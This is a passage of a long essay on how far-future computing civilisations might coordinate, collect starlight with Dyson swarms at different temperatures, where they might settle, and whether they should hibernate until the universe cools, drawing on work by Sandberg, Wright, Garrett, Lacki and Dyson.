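Eugene Leitl had made a similar objection in 1998, while discussing the Singularity with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his work on the risks of artificial intelligence. The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds more intelligent than humans take over technical progress. Yudkowsky did not expect it to produce a collection of individuals, because he thought that goals, like beliefs about the facts, converge at high levels of intelligence. According to his summary, Leitl expected many entities to compete, and evolution to build more robust systems than any designer could.

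Leitl pointed out that humans, despite their intelligence, have not turned the bacteria, flies and cockroaches around them into an orderly monoculture. He thought that a civilisation of clones would be highly unstable, since one faulty part could spread through it "like a brush fire". Yudkowsky replied that the complexity of harmful mutations rises only with the logarithm of computing power, so the defences need to grow only that fast. Multiplying a system's computing power by a million would then require only a fixed addition to its defences. He gave no derivation, and he set aside deliberate attacks because he did not expect any, an assumption that Shulman's rival superorganisms could not make.

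Yudkowsky's case for a single set of goals rested on a claim about ethics. In December of that year, Yudkowsky (1998) listed among his assumptions that moral questions have unique answers that do not depend on the observer. Fabulich (1998) objected the same day that a superintelligence might be no more able than anyone else to step outside its own system of values and pick the right one. That objection seems correct, because even if moral truths exist, a mind needs some reason to act on them, and thinking faster does not by itself provide one. Yudkowsky later dropped the claim and argued that great intelligence is compatible with almost any goal.

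He also made an argument that does not depend on ethics. He wrote that one method of gathering computing power will probably be far better than the alternatives, so every civilisation will choose it, whatever the civilisation's internal workings. His examples were expanding in all directions at the speed of light and diving into a black hole. Very different societies would then want the same resources. The argument assumes that one method is best for every purpose, but black holes and clouds of radiation suit different calculations.

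The two sides also disagreed less than it seemed. In July 1998, Leitl (1998) had allowed that evolution might produce extremely large individuals, perhaps with a hierarchical structure. Bostrom's definition also allows a singleton to contain a competitive ecology. Their main disagreement was over whether a higher authority would limit the competition.

Unity within each civilisation would not make civilisations alike either. Bostrom's 1997 essay describes a convergence hypothesis, that advanced civilisations grow more similar, and a rival hypothesis, that they split into a few diverging tracks. He illustrates the rival with a deliberately silly story in which every civilisation like ours develops one of two fervent religions, A or B, with about equal probability. The winning religion's followers use new technology to convert everyone and then fill the cosmos with whatever they value, perhaps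 giant centrifuges that spin trillions of copies of a prayer. Each world becomes perfectly united, but chance determines which religion it follows.

### Ruling across millions of light years

Distance limits the unity of a civilisation much as it limits the unity of a computer, but the delays are far longer. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation that fills a sphere with a radius of 50 megaparsecs (163 million light years), about the size of a supercluster of galaxies. A message travelling at the speed of light would take 326 million years to cross it, about a thousand times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

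If a region at the edge rebelled, an authority at the centre would learn of it 163 million years later, and any force it sent would take at least as long again to arrive. The authority would therefore have to station enforcers everywhere in advance.

Running minds more slowly would help with part of this problem. Software can run at any speed below its maximum, and a mind that runs slowly enough will experience a long delay as a short one. The table gives the slowdown that would make a crossing feel like one day.

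| Region | Time for a message to cross | Slowdown needed |
|---|---|---|
| The Oort Cloud, if its outer edge is 100,000 astronomical units from the Sun | 3.2 years | 1,200 times |
| The Milky Way | about 100,000 years | 37 million times |
| A sphere of radius 50 megaparsecs | 326 million years | 120 billion times |

Sandberg and colleagues think that a far-future civilisation could tolerate such delays because little would be happening outside it. If matter lasts until protons decay, which they put at 10³⁴ years or more, there is time for about 10²⁵ crossings. How much a civilisation has to slow down also depends on its goals. One that seeks local happiness can let each region run at its own speed, but one that must update a shared state everywhere before taking its next step has to wait for the slowest message.

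But slowing down helps a government only if everyone does it. A faction that kept running at normal human speed would have 326 million years to think and prepare for each day the government experienced. The government would therefore need fast local enforcers to watch for fast rebels, and those enforcers would experience millions of years without contact with it.

### Rules fixed before departure

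Eventually the messages stop altogether, because the universe's expansion is accelerating. It will carry apart any groups of galaxies that gravity does not hold together, until not even light can travel between them. Sandberg and colleagues expect the Local Group, which contains the Milky Way, to be entirely separate from the rest of its supercluster in about 100 billion years. They quote a criterion by which a sphere of radius 50 megaparsecs needs a mass of about 4 × 10¹⁷ Suns to hold together, which gives it a density roughly twenty times today's average for matter. The civilisation in their example could therefore lose contact with its own outer regions unless it started in an unusually dense part of the universe.

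They suggest that a civilisation could settle its policy before it launches its colonists. Those decisions might hold even after the colonies lose touch, especially if the rules enforce themselves. They say their argument requires very good, but not perfect, coordination. They add that a civilisation unsure of its values might build in room for alternatives, since nobody could renegotiate the plan later.

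Shulman's saved emulations would suit this purpose, although he does not discuss it. Every ship could carry the same tested officials and restore them whenever they drifted. Officials who started from the same state could also partly predict one another without exchanging messages, since each could ask what it would do in the other's place, but they would not know what had happened at the other's location. Whoever controlled the hardware in a distant galaxy could also alter the saved copy, and nobody outside could object for millions of years.

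The result might be one singleton as long as the regions can still affect each other, on the model of Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code. The local enforcers would have to be strong enough to put down any challenge, and the rules detailed enough to cover unforeseen cases. The second condition is very hard to meet over billions of years. If each region has to interpret the rules for itself, there are many decision-makers who share a constitution, and their interpretations may diverge.

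Once the regions can no longer affect each other, they no longer form one singleton. By Bostrom's definition, each region that still has a single authority is a separate singleton, however similar their laws. This may matter less for resource policy than it seems, because a region that is out of reach cannot take fuel from the others. Sandberg and colleagues note that a civilisation worried about invaders might welcome the growing gaps. The difficult period is the hundred billion years or so before separation, when neighbours can still attack one another but no central authority can respond in time.

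How much the separation matters depends on what the civilisation values. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation that cares about knowledge shared by all its members gains little by settling beyond the largest group of galaxies that will hold together. Distant colonies are still worth founding if it cares about happy or beautiful lives wherever they occur, even though the founders will never learn how the colonies turned out.

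## Which resources a computing civilisation needs

A biological civilisation needs warmth, air, water and food, so it is tied to a planet like the Earth or to sealed habitats that imitate one. It also needs a large area of lit surface, because nearly all its food comes from plants. Astronomers describe part of these needs with the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star at which a planet can have liquid water on its surface.

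Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, broaden the concept of a habitable zone by treating life as one kind of computation. They assess a place by how much computing it allows and how fast, how much energy it supplies, and what material could do the computing. The habitable zone is then the zone for computing that runs on organic molecules in water, and other kinds of computer have their own zones.

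For a society of software minds, the main inputs are energy, cold surroundings, matter and short distances between the parts that communicate. Stars, especially bright ones, emit large amounts of energy, but the space near them is hot. Space far from any star is cold, but light there is weak and solid matter is sparse. Solid matter collects in planets and belts of debris. Packing the parts closely together shortens the distances between them but makes heat harder to remove. Where a computing civilisation settles therefore depends on which input it runs short of first.

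### Catching a star's light

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an expanding society might surround its star with enough structures to use most of its light. Astronomers call this arrangement a Dyson sphere, although a swarm of separate objects is more plausible than a rigid shell, which would be unstable. Dyson had in mind living beings, who would need floors and walls. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, assumes a tonne of material per square metre, comparable to the wall of a building. A habitable sphere around the Sun would then have the mass of 60 Earths.

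Computers can manage with much less mass. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, considers a swarm of thin panels that collect light on one face and radiate waste heat from both. He assumes 5 grams per square metre, which is within the range of present solar-sail membranes. At 300 kelvin, panels that caught all the Sun's light would have a mass of about 2 × 10²¹ kilograms, roughly twice that of the dwarf planet Ceres. This figure excludes supporting structures and the computers themselves, but Lacki's habitats would be about 170,000 times heavier than the panels, so the excluded parts would have to be far heavier than the panels to make the two masses similar.

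The gap matters most around bright stars. Habitats must sit further from a brighter star to stay at a comfortable temperature, so their total mass grows in proportion to its luminosity. Lacki calculates that habitats around a red giant as massive as the Sun could need up to a thousand Jupiter masses of material, about the mass of the star. He also estimates, from a count of nearby stars, that about 97 per cent of starlight comes from stars brighter than the Sun. A biological civilisation would therefore need a very large amount of material to use most of a galaxy's light, while a software society could catch it with thin panels.

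### What cold surroundings are worth

How much computing the captured light can do depends on the temperature at which the swarm gives it up again. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, derives the maximum rate for machines that erase bits at the Landauer limit:

r = (4/3) × (L / kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T\*)

Here r is the number of erasures a second, L is the star's luminosity, T is the temperature of the swarm's radiating surface and T\* is the temperature of the star's surface, about 5,800 kelvin for the Sun.

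The middle factor is the available power divided by the minimum energy for one erasure. The last factor is the Carnot efficiency, the largest fraction of heat that an engine working between two temperatures can turn into work. It appears because starlight arrives with some entropy, which the swarm must also get rid of. The 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries a third more entropy than the same amount of heat flowing into a bath at the same temperature. Wright explains this by imagining a radiator that starts very cold and warms up as it takes on heat. The first joules leave at a low temperature, where each one carries away more entropy.

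Around the Sun, the formula gives 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second at 300 kelvin and 5.3 × 10⁴⁸ at 10 kelvin, about 32 times as many. A factor of 30 comes from each erasure needing less energy at the lower temperature, and the rest comes from the slightly higher Carnot efficiency.

A colder swarm needs more area. The power that a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so each square metre radiates 30⁴, or 810,000, times less at 10 kelvin than at 300 kelvin. To radiate the same power, the swarm needs about 810,000 times the area and must orbit 900 times further out. The table gives figures for flat panels of 5 grams per square metre that face the Sun and together catch all its light.

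| Temperature | Erasures a second | Mass of panels | Distance from the Sun | Time for a signal to cross the swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 2.1 × 10²¹ kg (2 Ceres) | 1.2 astronomical units | 20 minutes |
| 30 K | 1.8 × 10⁴⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ kg (3.5 Earths) | 120 | 34 hours |
| 12 K | 4.4 × 10⁴⁸ | 8 × 10²⁶ kg (0.4 Jupiters) | 760 | 9 days |
| 10 K | 5.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ kg (0.9 Jupiters) | 1,100 | 13 days |

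Each kilogram of panel supports about 26,000 times fewer erasures a second at 10 kelvin than at 300.

Garrett shows that weak sunlight isn't the obstacle for cold computers that it was for the farmers in the Oort Cloud. A panel is cold where sunlight is weak, and a cold panel needs a large area to shed its heat anyway. At any distance from the star, a flat panel settles at the temperature where the area it needs to collect energy equals the area it needs to radiate it. At 12 kelvin both come to about 425 square metres per watt, so a megawatt takes a panel about 21 kilometres on a side.

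Cold places also help computers that run far above the Landauer limit, because they allow the use of superconductors, which carry current without resistance only below a certain temperature. According to Garrett, objects warmed only by sunlight are cold enough for some high-temperature superconductors beyond about 9 astronomical units, roughly Saturn's distance from the Sun. For niobium, a metal that superconducts below 9.3 kelvin, the distance is about 900 astronomical units.

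The gains from moving outwards eventually stop, because a radiator can't lose heat to surroundings warmer than itself. The cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, fills all of space and sets a minimum temperature of 2.7 kelvin. Starlight raises that minimum to between 3.5 and 4 kelvin in the disc of the Milky Way.

### Small and hot, or wide and cold

Wright and Garrett agree on this physics but expect opposite designs. Wright stresses that extra mass adds little output. For a complete sphere, output is roughly proportional to 1/T, T falls with the square root of the radius, and mass grows with the square of the radius. Output therefore grows only as the fourth root of mass, so doubling the mass adds about 19 per cent, and a sphere needs 16 times the mass to produce twice the output.

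A builder with very little material should go to the opposite extreme from the cold swarm. Suppose there is enough for a single panel, and let x be its distance from the star's centre divided by the star's radius. The light it catches falls as 1/x². In Wright's model its temperature is T\*/√x, so its rate of erasure is proportional to

(√x − 1)/x².

This is largest at x = 16/9, less than one stellar radius above the surface. The panel would be at about 4,300 kelvin there, hotter than almost any solid can stand, so the builder should put it as close to the star as its parts can survive. Wright finds that more panels should go into the same region until they block most of the star's light, and that the swarm should spread outwards only after that. Since mass presumably takes effort to acquire, he expects even complete Dyson spheres to stay fairly warm.

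Garrett accepts these calculations but doubts that mass is always the scarce resource. A civilisation short of energy would want the most computing from each joule. It would have to build a cold swarm only once, so the longer it expected to last, the more it would gain from one. Garrett calls such a swarm a Slysh halo, after the astronomer V. I. Slysh, who in 1985 proposed searching for cold Dyson spheres. It would orbit where temperatures are between 5 and about 28 kelvin and would usually catch only a small part of the star's light.

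Garrett thinks debris could supply enough mass for swarms that handle up to about a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output. His mass estimates support this for small swarms. At 12 kelvin, panels weigh about 2 kilograms for each watt they handle, so a swarm handling humanity's present power use, about 2 × 10¹³ watts, would need a fifth of the mass of Halley's Comet. A swarm handling a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would need 8 × 10²² kilograms, somewhat more than the whole Kuiper belt, the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune.

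The Oort Cloud has at most about one Earth mass of comets by the estimate given earlier. Even if every gram were suitable, that would make enough 12-kelvin panels to process only 0.7 per cent of the Sun's light. Panels to process all of it would have a mass of 8 × 10²⁶ kilograms, or about 135 Earths. Thinner panels could reduce this mass by a factor of six at most, because sunlight would push very light panels away. Garrett calculates that a panel lighter than 1.5 grams per square metre would escape from the Sun if released from a body on a circular orbit, and that no orbit would hold a panel lighter than about 0.8 grams per square metre.

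A civilisation that wanted the full cold swarm would have to dismantle a giant planet. The Sun could supply the energy. Pulling Jupiter apart against its own gravity would take about 2 × 10³⁶ joules, which the Sun gives off in 170 years. Getting the right material would be harder, because Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium and panels need heavier elements. The builders would have to make those by fusion or bring them from somewhere else.

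The choice also depends on how many stars the civilisation can reach. The material for one complete 10-kelvin swarm would make 300-kelvin swarms around some 800,000 stars like the Sun, which together would perform 26,000 times as many erasures a second. The builders could use debris already orbiting each star instead of shipping panels across the galaxy. Each joule would power only 1/32 as many erasures, but starlight that nobody catches is lost anyway. As long as there are stars without swarms within reach, an expanding civilisation with limited material does better to build more hot swarms than to cool the ones it has.

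Cold swarms make more sense for a civilisation that has run out of stars, or one that chooses to stay at home. They also suit one that uses a fuel it can store, such as hydrogen in a tank, since it can save any energy it doesn't waste. Garrett suggests that civilisations might begin warm and close to their stars and move outwards as they mature. If so, one civilisation could use both designs at different times.

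### Matrioshka brains

The computer scientist Robert Bradbury proposed the Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells around a star that would use the star's heat more than once. The idea seems sound, since waste heat from a shell at 300 kelvin can still drive an engine that releases its own heat at 100 kelvin.

Wright shows that at the Landauer limit the inner shells add nothing. Let the inner shell be at T₁ and the outer one at T₂. Leaving out the constants, the inner shell's output is 1/T₁ − 1/T\* and the outer shell's is 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The terms in T₁ cancel, and the total is

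1/T₂ − 1/T\*,

which is exactly what the outer shell could do alone. The total depends only on how much entropy the light gains between the star and the outermost surface, so it makes no difference where along the way the computing happens. With less efficient engines, inner shells actually reduce the total. The inner shells also have to be built and steered, so a single outer layer is better.

Nesting does help activities that need a fixed amount of energy at any temperature. A pump does the same work with a joule whether its surroundings are warm or cold, and the heat it gives off can power another engine further out. Wright calculates that five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvin could deliver useful work equal to 3.56 times the star's output, because they use the same energy repeatedly. His examples of such activities are biospheres and computers that run well above the Landauer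 limit. The Matrioshka brain was designed as the ideal home for software minds, but it may therefore suit biological ones better, with habitats in a warm shell and machinery in the cold ones.

### Where the matter is

In the aestivation paper, Sandberg and colleagues list what a civilisation controlling a supercluster of galaxies would own. Most of the mass is dark matter, which physicists have detected only through its gravity and nobody knows how to build with. Condensed matter, meaning solids and liquids, makes up only about one part in 100,000. Most ordinary matter is gas, in stars or between them.

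Living bodies and computers both depend on that small solid fraction, since both need structures that keep their shape. Biological and computing civilisations differ more in how they use the rest. A biological civilisation can fuel reactors with hydrogen, but the number of people it can support depends on how much floor and soil it has. A computing civilisation can spread its solids into thin panels and use most of the gas for energy. It would therefore value gas more highly relative to rock than a biological civilisation would, though both would want some of each.

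The particular elements also matter. Lacki considers what it would take to build a "blackbox", a screen around an entire galaxy that absorbs all its light and radiates the energy at just above the temperature of the microwave background. Natural dust grains are a poor material for the screen because most of a grain's mass lies inside it, where it absorbs little long-wavelength light. A thin wire acting as an antenna can absorb as well as a grain while having only a thousandth of the grain's mass.

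A screen of magnesium wires with a radius of 33,000 light years would need about 2 million times the mass of the Sun. To collect that much magnesium, the builders would have to sift about 3 billion solar masses of gas, and the Milky Way has about 7 billion between its stars. Copper is a better conductor but so rare that they would need nearly 2,000 times all that gas. If carbon nanotubes, microscopic tubes of carbon atoms, performed ideally, the screen would need only 70,000 solar masses of carbon, which the builders could extract from 30 million solar masses of gas. A civilisation that learned to make good nanotubes would have much less reason to compete for metals, so its preferences among raw materials could change with its technology while its goals stayed the same.

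### Small stars and short distances

The delays in the last column of the table are a serious drawback for some kinds of society. Light takes nine days to cross a swarm that catches all the Sun's light and runs at 12 kelvin. Members who want to talk to each other, or a mind that spans the whole swarm, might prefer to give up some efficiency and stay warmer and closer together.

Another solution is to build around a fainter star. The distance at which a panel reaches a given temperature grows with the square root of the star's luminosity. Garrett estimates that panels around a red dwarf with 0.15 per cent of the Sun's output would be at 28 kelvin at a distance of 4 astronomical units and at 5 kelvin at 120. A signal would cross a 12-kelvin swarm of flat panels there in about eight hours. Because the mass of the panels depends on the power they handle, a swarm that caught all the star's light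 would need only a fifth of the Earth's mass.

Such a swarm would perform far fewer erasures a second than one around the Sun, but for much longer. Red dwarfs burn for around a trillion years, compared with about 10 billion for the Sun, and Garrett argues that one may supply a substantial fraction of the Sun's lifetime energy. They also make up about three quarters of the stars within 33 light years of Earth. A patient civilisation might therefore prefer them to brighter stars. A dim star would be much less useful to living bodies, because a habitable planet would have to orbit very close to it, and habitats around it would need as much material per watt as those around the Sun.

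### The cold edge of the Galaxy

Ćirković and Bradbury apply similar reasoning to the whole Milky Way. Starlight is densest near the centre and thins out towards the edge, so a large solid object is colder further out and can do more computing per joule. They predict that advanced civilisations will migrate to the outer disc. They call the region most favourable for computing the Galactic technological zone, by analogy with the Galactic habitable zone, where life is most likely to arise.

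Ćirković and Bradbury give other reasons for moving to the edge of the galaxy. Exploding stars and bursts of gamma rays are rarer there. They also see an advantage in the gas having fewer heavy elements, though this would be bad for a species that needs rocky planets. Stars make heavy elements by burning hydrogen, and most of the energy escapes. A civilisation that found unburnt gas could fuse it in reactors, keep the energy and make the heavy elements it needed. The supply of matter limits how far out a civilisation could move. Stars and gas thin out quickly, but dark matter thins out more slowly, so a civilisation that learned to use it could go much further.

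The thermal part of their case looks weak, however. By their figures, starlight near the Sun has an energy density of 7 × 10⁻¹³ ergs per cubic centimetre and the microwave background has 4 × 10⁻¹³, so the total is 2.75 times the background alone. For a surface that absorbs and emits all wavelengths equally well, temperature varies as the fourth root of energy density, so removing all the starlight would cool it by a factor of only 1.29. The migrants would give up most of the available matter for at most 29 per cent more erasures per joule. In the model they use, the disc is about ten times fainter at 49,000 light years from the centre than at the Sun's distance of 26,000. Moving from 1 to 1,000 astronomical units from a single star improves efficiency far more than crossing half the Galaxy.

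The prediction also depends on motives. Ćirković and Bradbury assume that advanced civilisations will maximise the efficiency of their information processing, whatever their biological or cultural origins. They admit that this is the most controversial item on their list. Whether such civilisations are computers or merely have them makes little difference to their analysis, they add.

That remark weakens the contrast between a computing civilisation and a biological polity. A human state that relied heavily on computers would have the same reasons to put them in cold places, even if its citizens stayed on Earth. Garrett thinks something like this may already have begun, since companies are developing solar-powered data centres for Earth orbit, partly because they can radiate heat to a cold sky. But the members of a software society can move out with the machines, so it needs no warm territory,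 except perhaps for things it chooses to keep there.

### What searches have found

Both designs would give off waste heat, because a swarm that captures starlight can't store the energy for long. A cold swarm emits as much power as a hot one, but at longer wavelengths and from a larger surface. Most searches so far have looked for structures between about 100 and 600 kelvin, which covers habitats and fairly warm computers. One project examined 100,000 galaxies and found no evidence that Dyson spheres surrounded most of their stars. Another surveyed five million stars in our Galaxy and found several candidates, but follow-up observations suggest that many of these are dusty galaxies behind the stars.

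Lacki looked for colder structures in a catalogue of sources from Planck, a space telescope that mapped the microwave background. A blackbox would show up as a patch or point slightly warmer than the background, with a distinctive spectrum. None of the catalogue's sources at 100 gigahertz had that spectrum. He concludes that no galaxy like the Milky Way within about 2.3 billion light years is a blackbox. That volume contains some 3 million galaxies. Combining this with other searches, he argues that societies using all the light of a galaxy are so rare that they basically don't exist in the observable universe.

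No comparable result exists yet for cold swarms around individual stars. Three surveys of dust around nearby stars have observed hundreds of stars at suitable wavelengths. Garrett estimates that they could in principle reveal a cold swarm that gives off about 10²⁰ watts, but nobody has reanalysed the data for this purpose. A swarm just below that limit would go undetected while using about 5 million times humanity's present power, which is less than a millionth of the Sun's output. A complete 10-kelvin swarm around a Sun-like star would be much brighter, and Planck should have recorded any within about 8,000 light years. Garrett notes that one might already be in the catalogues, misclassified as a natural cloud of cold dust.

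Astronomers could check a candidate swarm in three ways. Panels should emit almost equally well across the relevant wavelengths, whereas natural dust emits less efficiently at longer ones. The carbon monoxide in cold gas clouds produces recognisable spectral lines, which panels would not. A swarm would also move across the sky with its star, while a distant background galaxy would not appear to move.

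A null result reveals little about preferences unless there is independent evidence that civilisations exist. If one galaxy in a million were a blackbox, a search of 3 million galaxies would find three on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 5 per cent. Lacki's result therefore suggests that the fraction of galaxies that are blackboxes is below about one in a million. That fraction is the share of galaxies with a civilisation able to build a blackbox, multiplied by the share of those civilisations that choose to. If only a billionth of galaxies have such a civilisation, the search would almost certainly find no blackboxes even if every one of those civilisations chose to build one.

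The result counts against the stronger claim that capable civilisations are common and nearly all of them turn their galaxies into cold computers. If they are common, then most of them either want something else, can't agree on such a project, haven't finished it, or are lying dormant and giving off very little heat.

Finding a swarm would be more informative, although we couldn't tell from its temperature alone who lived there. A swarm at 1,000 kelvin could hardly consist of habitats for bodies like ours, and would suggest its builders were short of material. One at 10 kelvin would suggest they were short of energy. But living beings could also have an outermost layer that cold if they reused their waste heat through several shells, as in Wright's calculation.

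## Spending resources now or waiting for a colder universe

A civilisation that moves its computers outwards eventually reaches surroundings at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the microwave background, and gains almost nothing by going further. But the background cools as the universe expands, so the civilisation could get colder surroundings by waiting. The argument for waiting also assumes that minds lose little by it if they can pause. Whether they should wait depends on how much more computing they could do with the same fuel later and on the chance that they would still have it.

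### Dyson's hibernating societies

The idea of sleeping to make energy last goes back to Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, who tried to calculate whether life could continue for ever on a finite supply. Dyson assumed that a creature's structure makes it alive, whatever its material, so a suitable copy could live at a much lower temperature. The copy would do everything more slowly, in proportion to its temperature T. Each step of its thinking would also release less energy, again in proportion to T. Its power use would therefore be

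m = kfQT²

where Q is the number of bits the creature must process in one moment of consciousness and f sets how fast the moments pass. Dyson took a human moment to last about a second. A person gives off about 200 watts at 300 kelvin, which makes Q about 10²³ bits. At half the temperature, a creature would think half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought would need half as much energy.

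Below a certain temperature, the creature would produce heat faster than it could lose it. Dyson showed that the maximum power a given number of electrons can radiate falls as T³, while the creature's heat output falls only as T². His solution was for the creature to hibernate, thinking for a while and then sleeping while its radiator continued to shed heat. If the fraction of time it spent awake were proportional to T, its thinking per year would fall as T² and its energy use as T³.

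Suppose the society lowers its temperature over time as t⁻ᵖ. Its total thinking is then the integral of t⁻²ᵖ, which grows without limit if p is at most 1/2. Its total energy use is the integral of t⁻³ᵖ, which stays finite if p is more than 1/3. Dyson chose p = 3/8, which would let a society as complex as present humanity think forever on roughly the energy the Sun gives off in a few hours.

In the late 1990s, astronomers found that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, showed that Dyson's scheme fails in such a universe. Every observer in an accelerating universe has a horizon, a distance beyond which no new signal can ever arrive. Physicists calculate that this horizon produces faint radiation at a constant temperature. Dyson's society could not cool below that temperature, so each thought would require a minimum amount of energy,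 and a finite store of energy would allow only a finite number of thoughts. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* expresses the problem as a condition on p. A sleeping society cannot cool faster than its surroundings, so if the background temperature falls as t⁻ᑫ, p must be less than q. In a universe dominated by matter, q is 2/3, and Dyson's choice of 3/8 works. Once the background stops cooling, q is zero and no positive value of p works.

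Krauss and Starkman thought hibernation would fail even if the universe's expansion were not accelerating, because a sleeping society needs an alarm clock. The clock uses power, and any clock made from a finite number of particles eventually breaks while everyone who could repair it is asleep. They also pointed out that a finite society has a finite memory, so it must either erase things, which takes energy, or keep rearranging what it already has, which they did not count as life. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports Dyson's later answer that his core argument survives if analogue computers replace digital ones, though his scenario still fails if the expansion keeps accelerating. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman extended their conclusion to all information processing, since an accelerating universe gives any civilisation access to only a finite volume.

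These results rule out thinking for ever, at least in the universe as astronomers now describe it. A civilisation might still sleep to get more thinking out of finite resources.

### The aestivation argument

Sandberg and colleagues replaced Dyson's repeated hibernations with a single very long one, and offered the idea as an answer to the Fermi question of why nobody has seen any aliens. This answer requires some civilisations to have matured long before ours, spread over large volumes, solved their coordination problems, held their territory against others and then gone dormant almost invisibly. Hibernating could be a good plan even if no such civilisation exists.

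Their calculation starts from the Landauer limit. At 3 kelvin, one joule pays for about 3.5 × 10²² erasures, and the number grows in inverse proportion to the temperature. The expansion of the universe is becoming exponential, so the temperature of the background will fall as

T(t) = T₀e^(−Ht)

where T₀ is its present value and H is the long-run rate of expansion. By their figures, the temperature halves about every 10 billion years. It stops falling at the temperature of the horizon radiation, which they put at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. There, one joule would pay for 3.9 × 10⁵² erasures, about 10³⁰ times as many as now.

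Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the background will reach this floor in 1.4 trillion years, although their formula gives a figure closer to one trillion. An earlier paper, *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, gives 1.14 trillion.

On these figures, a civilisation would gain far more computing by waiting than by expanding its territory. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of the Earth, turned into energy and used at the end of the wait, would power more computing than the whole observable universe would if it were turned into energy and used today.

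The temperature floor also determines when to stop waiting. If the background cooled for ever, a joule would always be worth more later, and a civilisation following this rule would never use any energy. Sandberg and colleagues also see no point in starting early on a small scale, because a joule used 10 billion years too soon can erase only half as many bits, and one used 100 billion years too soon about a thousandth as many.

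### How much of the gain is attainable

The factor of 10³⁰ applies only to a machine as cold as the floor, and any machine that uses power warms itself. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation that fills a sphere of radius r and radiates perfectly from its surface. If it uses power P, its temperature is

T = [P/(4πσr²) + T_f⁴]^(1/4)

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units, and T_f is the floor. With a radius of 50 megaparsecs, a single watt is enough to keep the sphere at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin, about 10¹⁹ times the floor. Using less power helps only slowly because of the fourth root. A civilisation that cuts its power by a factor of 10,000 gets ten times as many erasures from its store and takes 10,000 times as long to use it.

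Close to the floor, the sphere would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from one erasure. Matter may not last long enough for this to be useful. Some theories predict that protons decay, and Sandberg and colleagues put their lifetime at 10³⁴ years or more in one passage and 10³³ years in another. In 10³⁴ years, the whole supercluster could perform only 10¹⁷ erasures near the floor, fewer than one joule allows today at room temperature.

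The table shows what a supercluster's ordinary matter could do as fuel at three temperatures.

| Working temperature | Time to use up the fuel | Erasures | Gain over working at 3 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 10³³ years | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ | 400,000 times |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years | about 10⁹³ | 300 million times |
| about 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10¹³² years | about 10¹¹⁵ | about 10³⁰ times |

(For the warmest case, the aestivation paper gives 10⁸⁰ erasures, which does not fit its own formula.)

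Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin the more realistic choice. The background will reach it in about 270 billion years, and the civilisation would then run on about 10¹⁰ watts, the output of a large power station. Below that temperature, most memory errors would come from quantum tunnelling, which cooling does not reduce. But using up the fuel at this rate would take 10¹⁰ times longer than a proton lifetime of 10³⁴ years. If protons decay after 10³³ or 10³⁴ years, the attainable gain is between 400,000-fold and a million-fold. Reaching the warmest temperature in the table would take about 180 billion years.

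Starlight could lengthen the wait. In the Sun's region of the galaxy, starlight alone would keep a black surface at about 3 kelvin. It would have to become about 10²² times weaker before the surface could cool to 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ kelvin. A civilisation inside a galaxy would have to shield its radiators, move away, extinguish the stars or wait trillions of years for red dwarfs to burn out. Even after the stars die, decaying protons and evaporating black holes will release more radiation. According to *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, these sources could delay the final temperature by many orders of magnitude.

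A civilisation might also get a cold heat bath without waiting, by using a black hole. A black hole's Hawking temperature falls as its mass rises, and is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin at a billion solar masses. Sandberg and colleagues mention such holes as a possible alternative to the sky, and calculate that one of this size will remain colder than the cosmic background radiation for 520 billion years. However, a radiator near the hole's temperature would lose heat extremely slowly, so the civilisation would have to work at a higher temperature and accept a smaller gain.

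### Does the entropy have to go into the sky?

Even a 400,000-fold gain would be a strong reason to wait if the energy needed to erase a bit really depended on the temperature of the sky. Bennett and colleagues agree that putting entropy into the sky takes less energy when the sky is colder, but they object that a civilisation has better places to put the entropy.

They begin with a model in which the aestivation argument works. A memory gradually fills with random bits. A machine erases them, using work from an energy store, and releases heat into a sky whose temperature T falls on a fixed schedule. The store can supply a great deal of work but can absorb almost no entropy, so the memory's entropy must go into the sky. Every erasure therefore requires the full Landauer limit of work at temperature T, and waiting for a lower T makes the store last longer. Sandberg confirmed that they had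 summarised his argument fairly, but they do not claim that he endorses the model.

Almost nothing in the real universe is like that store. Hot stars, cold planets and thin gas are far from equilibrium with each other, so they can absorb a lot of entropy themselves, like the two tanks of water in the first section. If each tank has heat capacity C (the energy needed to warm it by one kelvin) and their temperatures are T₁ and T₂, an ideal engine that runs until both tanks reach the average temperature can power

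(C / k ln 2) × ln[(T₁ + T₂)² / 4T₁T₂]

erasures. One litre of water at 360 kelvin and another at 280 kelvin could pay for about 7 × 10²⁴.

The formula does not include the temperature of the sky, so the civilisation gets the same number of erasures today as in a trillion years. Robin Hanson, one of the three authors, writes in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that there is no "penalty for early withdrawal".

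Eventually everything the civilisation owns reaches a single temperature, T_R, and the only difference left is between its store and the sky. Each joule that leaves the store then yields 1 − T/T_R joules of work in an ideal engine. Adding this up as the store cools to the temperature of the sky, and dividing by kT ln 2, gives the total number of erasures:

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

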